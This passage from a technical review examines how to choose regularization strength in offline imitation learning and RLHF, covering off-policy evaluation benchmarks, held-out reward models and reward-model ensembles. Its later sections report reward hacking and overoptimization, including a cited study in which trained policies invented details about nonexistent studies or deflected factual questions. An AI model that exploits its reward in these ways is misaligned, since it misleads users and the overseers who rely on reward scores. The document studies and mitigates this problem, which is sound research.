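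Practice varies. According to the same Hugging Face post, the developers of ACT, a widely used robot-imitation method, do load the policy with the lowest validation loss.

One of Mandlekar and colleagues' datasets shows a limit of selecting by held-out demonstrations. For each of 100 starting positions, an operator recorded one demonstration that placed a can in the bin and another that tossed it outside. A policy that reproduced this data perfectly would get the best expected held-out score but fail half the time, though the best checkpoints of a cloning method with memory of past observations succeeded 70% of the time. A team can avoid this problem by holding out only the successful demonstrations, but then someone has to label them.

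The team couldn't practically test every checkpoint on the real robots, so they reused settings tuned in simulation and ran only the final checkpoint, 30 times on each task. It succeeded in 96.7% of trials at lifting a cube, 73.3% at moving a can and 3.3% at assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it. In simulation, the best checkpoints of the same method, also working from camera images, had reached 100%, 98% and 67.3%. The comparison mixes the effect of selection with the difficulty of real hardware, but it gives an idea of how much the best simulated score can differ from a real robot's success rate.

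### How offline imitation papers tune

Researchers often tune offline methods with information that the intended users wouldn't have. CLARE, the offline inverse reinforcement learning method by Yue and colleagues, has two settings that control how cautious it is. One is the weight on a KL term that keeps the policy near the logged behaviour. It is 0.25 in every experiment, and the list of hyperparameters includes no reason for that value. The other, u, is a threshold on the estimated error of the learned simulator. A smaller u keeps the policy closer to well-covered data.

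For each dataset they tried u = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the value with the highest return under the true reward. They recommend tuning u in practice because the best value varies by task, but an offline user doesn't have that return to tune on. They did use held-out data to choose simulator networks, keeping the five of seven with the lowest prediction error. This is a proper use of held-out data because those networks are meant to predict.

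The paper reports the score at every u, so readers can calculate how much the selection helped. The best value was 0.6 in nine of the twelve datasets, 0.4 in three and 0.8 in none. Choosing among these three values at random would have scored 13% below the best on average, and 22% below it in datasets where half the data came from a random policy. The worst case was one of these datasets, for a simulated walker, where u = 0.8 scored 1,083 and u = 0.6 scored 2,990.

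CLARE's ranking against other methods is less sensitive to u than its scores are. On ten of the twelve datasets, CLARE beats every competitor at all three values of u. On one hopping-robot dataset it wins only at u = 0.6, and on another it loses at every value. Some final scores are slightly higher than those in the tuning table and others slightly lower, so lucky tuning runs probably didn't inflate them much. CLARE's advantage therefore looks real, but a user who had to guess u should expect lower returns than the paper reports.

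*SynIL* (2026), a later paper that learns a reward from imperfect demonstrations, uses the true reward even more directly. It sets one parameter of its reward-fitting step by hand to get "the highest correlation with the true reward". That correlation is close to the ρ that Laidlaw and colleagues' formula requires, and a team without the true reward can't calculate it. However, the parameter is 0.05 in both of the paper's benchmarks, so it may not need much tuning.

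*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) learns from both expert and undesirable demonstrations. It sets its two main coefficients separately for each of 16 datasets, one between 0.2 and 0.8 and the other between 3 and 30. Even for a single task, moving an object with a robotic hand, the second coefficient is 30 with one dataset and 3 with another, so someone with a new dataset would have a tenfold range to choose from.

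Researchers also do this when comparing methods. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tuned each algorithm by its highest average reward over 10 trial runs, taking the best of 10 evaluations during training.

*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) takes an approach closer to what a user could do. It sets the scale of its learned reward to 1.25 throughout the paper, then shows how performance changes at other values. Performance is mostly stable, although a value of 2.0 causes a large drop in a maze task. This comparison still uses the true reward, but it shows readers how much a poor guess can hurt performance.

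### What tuning on the true reward hides

Hussenot and colleagues measured how much tuning by true return can inflate a method's results. In the manipulation tasks, all three algorithms did much better when configurations were chosen by true return than by any substitute. Some of the policies chosen this way even outscored the demonstrator they were meant to imitate, which the researchers regard as an artifact of the selection.

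Tuning on the true reward can also change which method looks best. The researchers tested whether settings chosen by true return on one task would work on another. The results below are for Ant, a four-legged walking robot, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

| Algorithm | Settings chosen on Ant itself | Settings chosen on Hopper, a one-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
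| Behavioural cloning | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial imitation learning | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| PWIL | 1.03 | 0.74 |

Cloning ranks last when the true reward is available for tuning, but first when settings are borrowed from Hopper. With the Hopper settings, adversarial imitation is hardly better than random. A paper that reported only the results tuned with the true reward would lead an offline team to choose a method the team couldn't tune.

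Borrowing settings from other tasks worked better with more source tasks, but even settings chosen on all the other tasks in a suite did worse than those chosen by state divergence on the task itself. Hussenot and colleagues therefore want papers to select settings using only what imitation learning allows, and to compare algorithms on their sensitivity to those settings as well as their best scores. An offline method can't use trial runs either, which leaves action error, held-out likelihood, or estimates of each policy's value from the logged data.

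## Offline policy selection from logged data

Held-out demonstrations can show how closely a policy resembles the demonstrator, but not whether it does better. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by another policy to estimate how much reward a candidate policy would earn, without running it. In offline policy selection, a team estimates the value of the policy trained at each β this way and keeps the one with the highest estimate.

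Offline policy selection needs logged data that includes rewards. In the studies below, these are true rewards from a simulator, a video game or a record of whether a robot finished its task. A team that has only demonstrations has to use the learned reward instead, so the published results come from an easier problem. Using the learned reward in place of the true one matters more than the choice of estimator.

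### Reweighting the logged returns

Importance sampling reuses the returns in the log. It multiplies each trajectory's return by a weight that compares how likely the candidate policy and the reference were to make the recorded choices:

w = ∏_t π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)

The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the candidate policy's value, as long as the reference policy has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take in the same state. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the weights, so the team doesn't need a simulator.

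Multiplying many ratios makes the weights very uneven. For a single choice, the average squared weight is 1 + χ², which is the coverage κ from the error-bound formulas. For H identical and independent choices, it is κ^H. Dividing the number of logged trajectories by κ^H gives a rough effective sample size.

Suppose a task repeats the 80/20 demonstrator's choice 50 times, and the log contains 10,000 trajectories. The first option earns 1.39 (ln 4) each time it is chosen, and the second earns 0. These rewards equal the demonstrator's earlier learned reward with α = 1, shifted by a constant, so each β gives the same choice probabilities as before.

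| β | KL over the whole trajectory (nats) | Average squared weight | Effective number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 354 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 15,600 | less than 1 |
| 0.25 | 10.8 | 63,600 | less than 1 |

At β = 0.25, the policy picks the first option all 50 times in 95% of runs. The demonstrator does this about once in 70,000 trajectories, so 87% of such logs contain no example of it. The importance sampling estimate is then far too low. If the log contains one example, that trajectory's weight is about 67,000 and the estimate is more than six times the highest possible return. Importance sampling can give a usable estimate for β = 1, but its ranking of the weaker penalties depends on which trajectories happen to be in the log.

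Normalizing the weights to sum to one keeps the estimate within the range of the logged returns, and capping large weights also helps, but both introduce bias. The formula also requires the reference's action probabilities. For their tests of importance sampling in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) estimated these probabilities by cloning the logged behaviour.

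DICE, another family of estimators, avoids the long product by estimating the occupancy ratio μ_π/μ_ref directly and using it to weight the logged rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty requires the same ratio.

### Fitted values and simulated runs

Fitted Q evaluation trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the future reward from taking action a in state s and following the candidate policy afterwards. For each logged transition, with reward r and next state s′, it calculates the target

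r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where γ is the discount factor and π(s′) is the action the candidate would take next. It trains the network towards these targets, recalculates them with the improved network, and repeats. The estimate of the policy's value is the average of Q over the log's initial states, with the candidate choosing the first action.

This method would easily rank the candidates in the 50-choice example, since it only has to learn the value of each option, and both appear many thousands of times in the log. It is less reliable when the candidate often chooses actions that are rare in the log, which happens more with a smaller β. The network must then extrapolate to estimate Q(s′, π(s′)), and any error spreads to earlier states through the next round of targets. If a clinic's records contain no case of treatment C, the method's estimate for a policy that often chooses C is mostly a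 guess.

Model-based evaluation trains a simulator on the log, runs the candidate policy in it and averages the returns. The estimate is good if the simulator is accurate, but small errors can compound over a long run. A weakly regularized policy is more likely to reach states that the demonstrator never visited, where the simulator had the least training data. Doubly robust methods combine importance sampling with fitted values to reduce the variance of the weighted returns.

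### When the ranking was reliable

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) report the most encouraging results in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to using camera images to control a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. For each task, they trained 256 policies with different settings, ranked them with fitted Q evaluation, and ran each one for 100 episodes to measure its actual value.

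The comparison covered three algorithms that differ in how closely they keep to the data. Behavioural cloning, which imitates the logged actions, keeps the closest. Critic regularized regression (CRR) also imitates them, but gives more weight to those with high estimated value. D4PG maximizes estimated value without any regularization towards the data.

For cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between estimated and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, it was quite low, which also made the ranking of all the policies together unreliable. The value functions learned during training were less accurate than fitted Q evaluation because they overestimated nearly every policy, especially D4PG's. On the humanoid tasks, they made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst.

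Paine and colleagues recommend using an algorithm that keeps policies near the data, running a new fitted Q evaluation on each policy, and ranking the policies by their estimated value at the start of an episode. Ranking by the value function's prediction error worked poorly.

A sweep over β covers the same range as these algorithms, from near-cloning at large β to something like D4PG as β approaches zero. The ranking would probably be most reliable among candidates with large β and least reliable among those with small β. Since the errors were overestimates that grew as policies moved away from the data, selection would tend to favour too small a β. The study varied a coefficient in CRR that controls how strongly the algorithm favours high-value actions, using values of 0.1 and 10, but the paper breaks down its rankings by algorithm and task, not by this coefficient.

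The regret figures are also for a slightly easier problem than picking a single policy. Regret was often close to zero for cloning and CRR, but this is the regret of the best policy among the top five, and identifying it requires running all five.

### Results on the DOPE benchmark

Fu and colleagues built the DOPE (Deep Off-Policy Evaluation) benchmark to compare estimators on the same tasks. In its easier half, the data were collected throughout online training and cover many situations, and the candidate policies were trained offline on those data. The table shows rank correlations for some of these tasks and the median over all nine.

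| Estimator | Swinging up a pole | Running humanoid | Inserting a ball | Inserting a peg | Median of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.23 | 0.91 | −0.72 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| DICE | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.42 | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| Simulator, simpler network | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Fitted Q, distributional | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.63 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
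| Fitted Q, squared error | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.70 | −0.48 | 0.70 |
| Simulator, autoregressive | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.90 |

The autoregressive simulator, which predicts the parts of the next state one after another, has by far the best median, but its ranking on the ball task was worse than random. Importance sampling has the worst median but was among the best methods on the humanoid task. The two versions of fitted Q evaluation differ mainly in their loss function and in how they represent values, yet their correlations on the humanoid task were 0.74 and −0.02. A team without the true values could not know which method to trust on its own task.

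The methods also failed in different ways. When they did badly, the autoregressive simulator gave all the policies similar values, while distributional fitted Q evaluation severely overestimated poor policies. The second failure is more dangerous for someone choosing β.

A high rank correlation didn't guarantee a good pick. Importance sampling had a correlation of 0.91 on the humanoid task, but the best of its top five policies still fell short of the best candidate by 31% of the gap between the best and worst candidates. For the doubly robust method, the shortfall was 9% on a running cheetah task, with a correlation of 0.56, and 56% on a finger-turning task, with a correlation of 0.67.

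In the harder half of DOPE, the data come from sources such as human operators and narrowly trained agents, and the candidate policies were trained separately through online interaction. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.25 there, compared with 0.69 in the easier half. No method was reliably robust to a change of dataset. In the four-legged robot mazes, only importance sampling had a correlation consistently above zero.

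The candidates in a sweep over β were trained on the logged data, as in the easier half, but demonstrations often cover a narrow range of behaviour, as in the harder half. Fu and colleagues add that, in their experience, every method works better when the logged policy is a noisy version of the candidate. The demonstrator is a noisy version of the candidate when β is large, because the candidate is then only a mildly sharpened copy of the demonstrator, so estimates should again be better at large β.

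Estimators have improved since then. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models, a type of learned simulator from 2024, as the state of the art on DOPE and significantly better than earlier methods.

### A tournament between value functions

These estimators have their own settings, such as the size of the network in fitted Q evaluation. Choosing those settings requires knowing which ones rank policies correctly, which is the original problem again. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) uses the batch value-function tournament (BVFT) to try to avoid this.

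BVFT ranks the value functions that most offline algorithms produce alongside their policies. It relies on the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)], which the optimal value function Q* satisfies exactly, so a candidate that violates the equation is not Q*.

A value function can be checked by averaging the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation over the logged transitions, but this counts randomness in the environment as error. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Ignoring discounting, the action's correct value is 5. Every transition then differs from that value by 5, so even a perfect value function has an average squared error of 25 on these transitions.

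Averaging over transitions from the same situation would cancel the randomness, but in a large problem the same situation may never occur twice. BVFT uses the candidates to group situations. For each pair of candidates Q_i and Q_j, it sorts the logged state–action pairs into cells where both functions are roughly constant. It then averages r + γ · max Q_i(s′, a′) within each cell and measures how far Q_i is from these averages. A candidate's score is its largest deviation over all pairings, and BVFT selects the candidate with the lowest score. If Q* is among the candidates, it is the only one that scores zero given unlimited data covering every state and action.

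If the cells are too narrow, each contains a single transition and the score is the same as the obvious check, but if they are too wide, the score includes rounding error. Zhang and Jiang calculate the score at several widths and use the lowest score, which performed almost as well as the best fixed width chosen in hindsight.

On five Atari games, BVFT picked policies about as well with 50,000 transitions as fitted Q evaluation did with a million. It also avoided the occasional severe failures of a popular shortcut, which is to pick the policy whose own value function predicts the most reward. But in continuous-control tasks, no version of BVFT consistently beat a random choice when it used the value functions from training, because those were poor estimates. Refitting the values with fitted Q evaluation fixed this, but ranking policies by the refitted values alone worked equally well.

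BVFT may be more useful for choosing the evaluator's settings. Zhang and Jiang ran fitted Q evaluation with several settings for each policy, used a version of BVFT to pick the most consistent fit, and ranked the policies by the chosen values. This did about as well as the best single setting, and they didn't need to know in advance which setting that was.

The method compares every pair of candidates, so the computation it needs grows with the square of their number. This is manageable for five values of β but could be a problem for hundreds of saved checkpoints.

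### Tests that varied the strength itself

Most of these studies varied many settings together, so they give little direct evidence about regularization strength. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence. They trained policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL), varying only the number of training steps and the regularization coefficient.

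CQL lowers the estimated values of actions that the policy favours and raises those of logged actions. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) state in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that this is equivalent to maximizing estimated return minus α times a divergence from the logged policy. The divergence is chi-squared, so α is a regularization strength in the same sense as β.

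For each of two Atari games, Liu and colleagues split a sample of one million transitions in half, using one half to train policies and the other to choose among them. They compared fitted Q evaluation and their own method, IBES, with random selection. Neither method consistently did better than random. In a separate test with 90 CQL policies per game, fitted Q evaluation also ranked the policies poorly.

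CQL keeps policies near the data, so meeting Paine and colleagues' first condition does not guarantee a reliable ranking. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since Zhang and Jiang also found that fitted Q evaluation got much worse on Atari with fewer than a million transitions. The results cover only two games and five random seeds, but they are the most direct test here of choosing a regularization coefficient by off-policy evaluation, which performed badly even with the true reward.

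IBES also uses the Bellman equation, training a network to predict how far each candidate departs from it. It chooses the network's size using held-out transitions, as in ordinary supervised learning. In simple control tasks with well-covered data, IBES needed less data than the other Bellman-error methods. In those tests, BVFT did about as well as the obvious check it was meant to improve on, even on the cart-pole task, where Zhang and Jiang had found a clear advantage for BVFT. Shortlisting ten candidates with fitted Q evaluation and then picking one with IBES worked better than either method alone.

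Both BVFT and IBES need a nearly optimal value function among the candidates. Liu and colleagues give the example of a value function that is 100 times Q*. Its policy is optimal, because multiplying every value by 100 leaves the best action unchanged, but it violates the Bellman equation badly and would rank below a noisy copy of Q*.

### Reading the strength from training curves

Kumar and colleagues' workflow for CQL uses statistics from training instead of estimates of each policy's value. It includes rules for adjusting α.

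The main statistic is the average estimated value of the logged actions. In a good run, it rises and then levels off. If it rises and then falls, the run is overfitting, and the team should use the checkpoint at the peak and restrict the network's capacity, for example with dropout. If the value still falls, the regularization strength α is probably too large and the team should reduce it.

For the opposite problem, the workflow uses the CQL penalty term, which compares the values of favoured actions with those of logged ones. A high penalty suggests that the policy prefers unlogged actions whose values the network may be overestimating. The team first tries a larger network. If that doesn't lower the penalty, α is too small, and the team should raise α until the penalty ends below zero.

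These rules need no trial runs, but the main experiments barely test them. Kumar and colleagues took α = 1.0 from earlier work and used it in every main experiment because it worked without tuning. In an appendix, they test the rules for α in simulation.

The results on real robots come from other parts of the workflow. On one robot, the standard policy failed all 12 trials of putting a lid on a pot and all 12 of opening a drawer. The larger network that the workflow recommended succeeded in 9 of the lid trials and 8 of the drawer trials. On a second robot, the recommended checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and three later checkpoints succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. The change from 0 to 9 successes is convincing, but the difference between 7 and 4 out of 9 could easily be luck.

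### Why selection can be impossibly hard

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than estimating the value of each one, even though choosing requires only their order. Suppose you had a reliable way to select the better of two policies and wanted to estimate the value of a policy π. You could add an opening choice to the task, where one option ends the episode with a known reward and the other starts π. If the selector picks π, you raise the reward, and if it picks the reward, you lower it. Each comparison can halve the range of possible values, so seven are enough to narrow a value between 0 and 100 down to within 1.

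Any task where off-policy evaluation is hard therefore yields a task where policy selection is hard. With A actions and H steps, reliably selecting a policy within ε of the best candidate can require on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² logged episodes. For two actions and 50 steps, A^(H−1) is already more than 500 trillion.

No practical log is that large, but a sweep over β isn't necessarily the worst case, because all its candidates are variations on the policy that collected the data. At β = 1 in the 50-choice example, importance sampling needs hundreds of times more data than running the policy would, and at β = 0.25 it needs tens of thousands of times more. Fitted values can avoid the need for this extra data if the network can represent the true values and the log covers what the candidates do. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues for choosing among nested classes of value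 functions, but say that theoretically sound methods like this depend on strong assumptions or work only in specialized settings.

Another approach is to make the choice of strength matter less. Cheng and colleagues introduced ATAC in 2022, an offline algorithm that they claim improves on the logged policy over a range of strengths. It scores each policy by its advantage over the logged policy, assuming the least favourable value function that roughly fits the data. The logged policy has no advantage over itself, so the best-scoring policy can't score below zero at any strength. In theory, the best-scoring policy then does at least as well as the logged policy, provided that its true value function is one of those the algorithm considers. The strength still affects the size of the improvement. Liu and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to be robust to one setting still have others,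 which their developers tuned by running policies in the environment.

### With a learned reward, the weakest penalty wins

Now suppose the log contains the learned reward instead of the true one, and the evaluator is perfect. Let V(π) be the expected learned reward of policy π and D(π) its divergence from the reference. Let π₁ be the best policy at β₁ and π₂ the best at a smaller coefficient, β₂. Each is at least as good as the other under its own objective:

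V(π₁) − β₁·D(π₁) ≥ V(π₂) − β₁·D(π₂)

V(π₂) − β₂·D(π₂) ≥ V(π₁) − β₂·D(π₁)

Adding the two lines gives D(π₂) ≥ D(π₁), and the second line then gives V(π₂) − V(π₁) ≥ β₂·(D(π₂) − D(π₁)) ≥ 0.

So the learned value never falls as β decreases, and a perfect evaluator will rank the smallest β on the list first, possibly tied with others. The proof holds for tasks of any length and for any divergence, so it covers the penalized objective that Kumar and colleagues attribute to CQL. Likewise, the learned value never falls as a divergence budget grows, because a larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does.

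In the clinician example, off-policy evaluation with the learned reward selects β = 1, the smallest value considered, whatever treatment C is really worth. The regret is zero if C is worth 5 and 2.27 if it is worth −5. Held-out likelihood always selects the clinician's own policy, regardless of the true reward.

BVFT and IBES have the same problem because they look for the optimal value function, which for a learned reward belongs to the policy trained with no penalty. ATAC would likewise guarantee an improvement in learned reward. The proof doesn't apply to Kumar and colleagues' rules, since they don't compare policies by value, but their statistics come from the same learned reward and can't be used to tell whether that reward is wrong.

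In practice, an evaluator that uses the learned reward may still choose a moderate β. In the 50-choice example, importance sampling with 10,000 trajectories would usually reject β = 0.25 because the log contains no run like that policy's. The estimate peaks at a moderate β because of the size of the log, and with enough data the method would choose 0.25. A team might mistake this peak for the point where overoptimization begins. An evaluator that deliberately penalizes poorly covered policies would also favour a larger β, but the penalty would have to allow for error in the learned reward, and the team would again have to assume how large that error is.

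A moderate choice can also reflect a real failure in training. The proof assumes that each policy maximizes its objective, but actual policies train on estimated values or in a learned simulator and may exploit errors in either, as D4PG did on the humanoid tasks. Such a policy would earn less learned reward than one that stayed closer to the demonstrator. A good evaluator could detect this, and it would make sense to discard the policy. Off-policy evaluation can therefore correct errors in the estimated dynamics and values, but not errors in the learned reward.

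Testing whether the learned reward is misleading requires comparing the candidate policies on a different measure. This could be a second reward model or an outcome such as survival, which hospital records may contain. Off-policy evaluation could estimate how each candidate would affect that outcome. The estimates would have all the weaknesses seen in the benchmark results, but they could at least reveal that a policy with a high learned reward would lead to more deaths.

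## Held-out reward models and ensembles

A second reward model is often the easiest independent measure to obtain, because a team can build one from data it already has. The team splits its preference comparisons or demonstrations in two and fits a reward model to each part. It then trains a policy against the first model at each value of β and scores each policy with the second, held-out model. The team keeps the policy with the highest held-out score, or stops weakening the penalty once the two models' scores diverge.

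For a language model, the judge scores a sample of responses from each policy. For one-step choices like the clinician's, the team can calculate a policy's average score from its action probabilities. In longer offline tasks, the team has to estimate that average by off-policy evaluation, which adds its own errors.

Whether the judge's score peaks in the right place depends on a covariance. Write j for the judge's score and r for the learned reward used in training. As with the true reward,

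d E[j] / d(1/β) = Cov(j, r)

over the outputs that the policy produces. If j = r* + e, where r* is the true reward and e is the judge's error, this slope differs from the slope of the true reward by Cov(e, r). The two curves peak at the same β if the judge's error is uncorrelated with the learned reward at that point. A judge can therefore make large random errors and still find the peak, because they average out over many outputs. But if it overrates the same outputs as the training model, its score keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, and the team picks too small a β.

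This can happen even if the judge shares only part of the error. In the clinician example, the learned reward for treatment C is 5. Suppose C's true reward is −5 and the judge scores A and B correctly. Any judge that scores C above 0.46 selects β = 1, the worst of the candidates, even though its error on C may be little more than half the training model's. A judge that scores C at 0 selects β = 2, for a regret of 0.30. The team keeps the clinician's policy only if the judge scores C below about −2.9.

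### Splitting preference data in half

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They split their human preference comparisons in half and trained reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They then trained policies of the same seven sizes against reward models from one half. One experiment used the 52-billion-parameter reward model for every policy, and another used a reward model of each policy's own size. Throughout training, they scored every policy with all seven held-out reward models, which were trained on the other half.

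The two scores agreed closely at first, up to about 150,000 training samples in one run, but the held-out score eventually fell behind. Bai and colleagues concluded that reward models become less robust at higher scores and that larger ones are more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly when the 52-billion-parameter model scored them. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that damage builds up more slowly with larger reward models.

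The researchers fixed β at 0.001 rather than using the split to choose it, and they say the penalty might have been unnecessary. KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 raises the predicted chance of winning a comparison only from 50% to 52.5%. Their experiment varied the length of training instead of β. They report where the scores diverged but not where the held-out score peaked, so stopping at 150,000 samples might have been too early.

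The paper also warns that the experiments aren't conclusive, because the two models may fail in correlated ways. It gives an example of a failure that a judge could easily share. The reward models strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of how US presidential elections work over an answer that admitted ignorance.

A split also leaves less data for training. Under the upper bound in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, halving 300,000 comparisons lowers the largest possible gain by less than 3% if every response is relevant to every prompt. Halving 600 comparisons lowers it by 5%, or by 13% if only 1% of responses are relevant. The loss may be larger for small datasets, since Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. After choosing β, a team could refit the reward on all the data, but it would have no held-out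 data left to check the new model.

### How closely the judge is related to the training model

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much a judge's independence depends on how it was trained. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of text they saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

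Ordinary validation hardly distinguishes these models. The middle-sized ones averaged 69.3% accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 55% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they didn't. The table shows how various models scored the picks.

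| Summaries to choose from | Score from the model that picked | Judge with the same pretraining | Judge with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.03 |
| 64 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |

With 64 summaries, the overstatement is 0.56 when measured with a judge that had different pretraining, but only 0.16 with a judge that had the same pretraining. Both reward models in Bai and colleagues' test came from base models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the test understated the problem.

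The two stopping rules lead to opposite choices here. The scores diverge as soon as there are two summaries to choose from, so a team that stopped at the first departure would hardly optimize at all. Both judges' scores are still rising at 64, so a team looking for a peak would choose the largest number available. Any selection favours outputs that the training model overrates, so a gap can appear early even while the true reward is still rising. The departure rule therefore needs a tolerance, which the team has to choose, and the peak rule needs a judge whose errors differ enough from the training model's.

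Reward models built on base models from different developers may provide such a judge. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from three families on the same pool of preference data. Policies trained against a Qwen-based model learned to invent details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained against a Llama-based model learned to deflect, leaving 67% to 98% of factual questions unanswered. The Llama-based model did not score the original Qwen policy's responses higher when they contained invented details, so it might have been a useful judge of policies trained against the Qwen-based model.

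The study also found that reward models score policies from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high relative to other families. This bias hardly changed as selection grew stronger, and all the candidates in a sweep come from the same base model, so it largely cancels out when they are compared. For choosing β, it is therefore more important for the judge to differ from the training reward model than from the policy.

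### Ensembles inside training

A team can also put several reward models into the training objective. This makes the learned reward harder to exploit, but the team still has to choose β. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

- mean: (1/k) · Σ r_i
- minimum: min r_i
- mean minus variance: (1/k) · Σ r_i − λ · Var(r_i)

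Suppose four models score a response at 2 and a fifth scores it at 7, while all five score another response at 2.5. The first response has the higher mean (3 against 2.5) but the lower minimum (2 against 2.5). Its variance is 4, so subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, gives it a score of 1 and also ranks it below the second. If all five models had wrongly scored the first response at 7, all three objectives would have ranked it higher.

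The right λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Variance is in squared units, so doubling every reward changes the balance between the mean and the variance unless λ is halved. Eisenstein and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the standard deviation instead. They also point out that comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. If two models have different constants, their scores aren't comparable and taking the minimum is meaningless. To address this, they added a small term to the training loss that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

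Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data with different seeds. In some experiments they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, they found no overoptimization when they scored responses by the ensemble's minimum reward or by its mean minus a variance penalty. Using the mean alone led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

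Without a KL penalty, the two cautious objectives reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. With noisy labels, they needed only β = 0.01 to prevent it, whereas single reward models needed β = 0.2, which greatly lowered their gold score. At every β tested, the cautious objectives did at least as well as the average single model. The paper's main comparison uses the β with the best final gold score for each method, so it shows how well an ensemble can perform when β is chosen well.

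Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller benefit with human preference data. They trained policies at a range of β values and scored them with T5-XXL, a larger reward model fitted to the same preferences. These scores are for assistant responses with the smallest reward models, where each ensemble used the mean of five models.

| β | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
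|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The best β fell by only a factor of two, and smaller values still lowered the score. The ensembles made almost no difference at β = 0.2 and above, but they made a small β much less damaging, particularly when their members had different pretraining. With the middle-sized reward models, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score for a single model from 1.83 to 1.51, while the scores for both ensembles kept rising.

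Different pretraining also helped in best-of-64 sampling. With the largest reward models, responses picked by the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining beat the original policy's Reddit summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with the same pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to preference data leaving open how a reward model should score unusual outputs. In their account, pretraining helps determine those scores, so models that share a pretraining tend to score such outputs similarly. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adds some indirect support. It found that one reward model with three output heads reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models, so separate fine-tuning may add little diversity.

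A reward model used in training can't also be used for held-out evaluation. A team with five reward models could train against four and hold out the fifth. In Coste and colleagues' tests, ensembles of four mostly did about as well as ensembles of five, so holding one out might reduce performance only slightly.

### Evidence on choosing β

None of these studies measured the selection regret from choosing β with a held-out reward model. Bai and colleagues kept β fixed, and Coste and colleagues chose it by gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues published scores for a full range of β values, but most of those scores came from T5-XXL, which is itself the kind of judge a team might use to choose β.

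For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, T5-XXL gave its highest scores at the smallest β tested, 0.01, for single models and every ensemble. The researchers also compared policies using PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data. This comparison showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL grew. A judge fitted to the same preference data would therefore probably favour too small a β, as the covariance formula predicts, but the size of the resulting loss is unknown.

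*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing a checkpoint. It scores each saved checkpoint by the average reward on the training samples where the model was least certain, for example the hardest 3%. This needs no second reward model, but if the reward is learned, errors in the reward also affect the scores.

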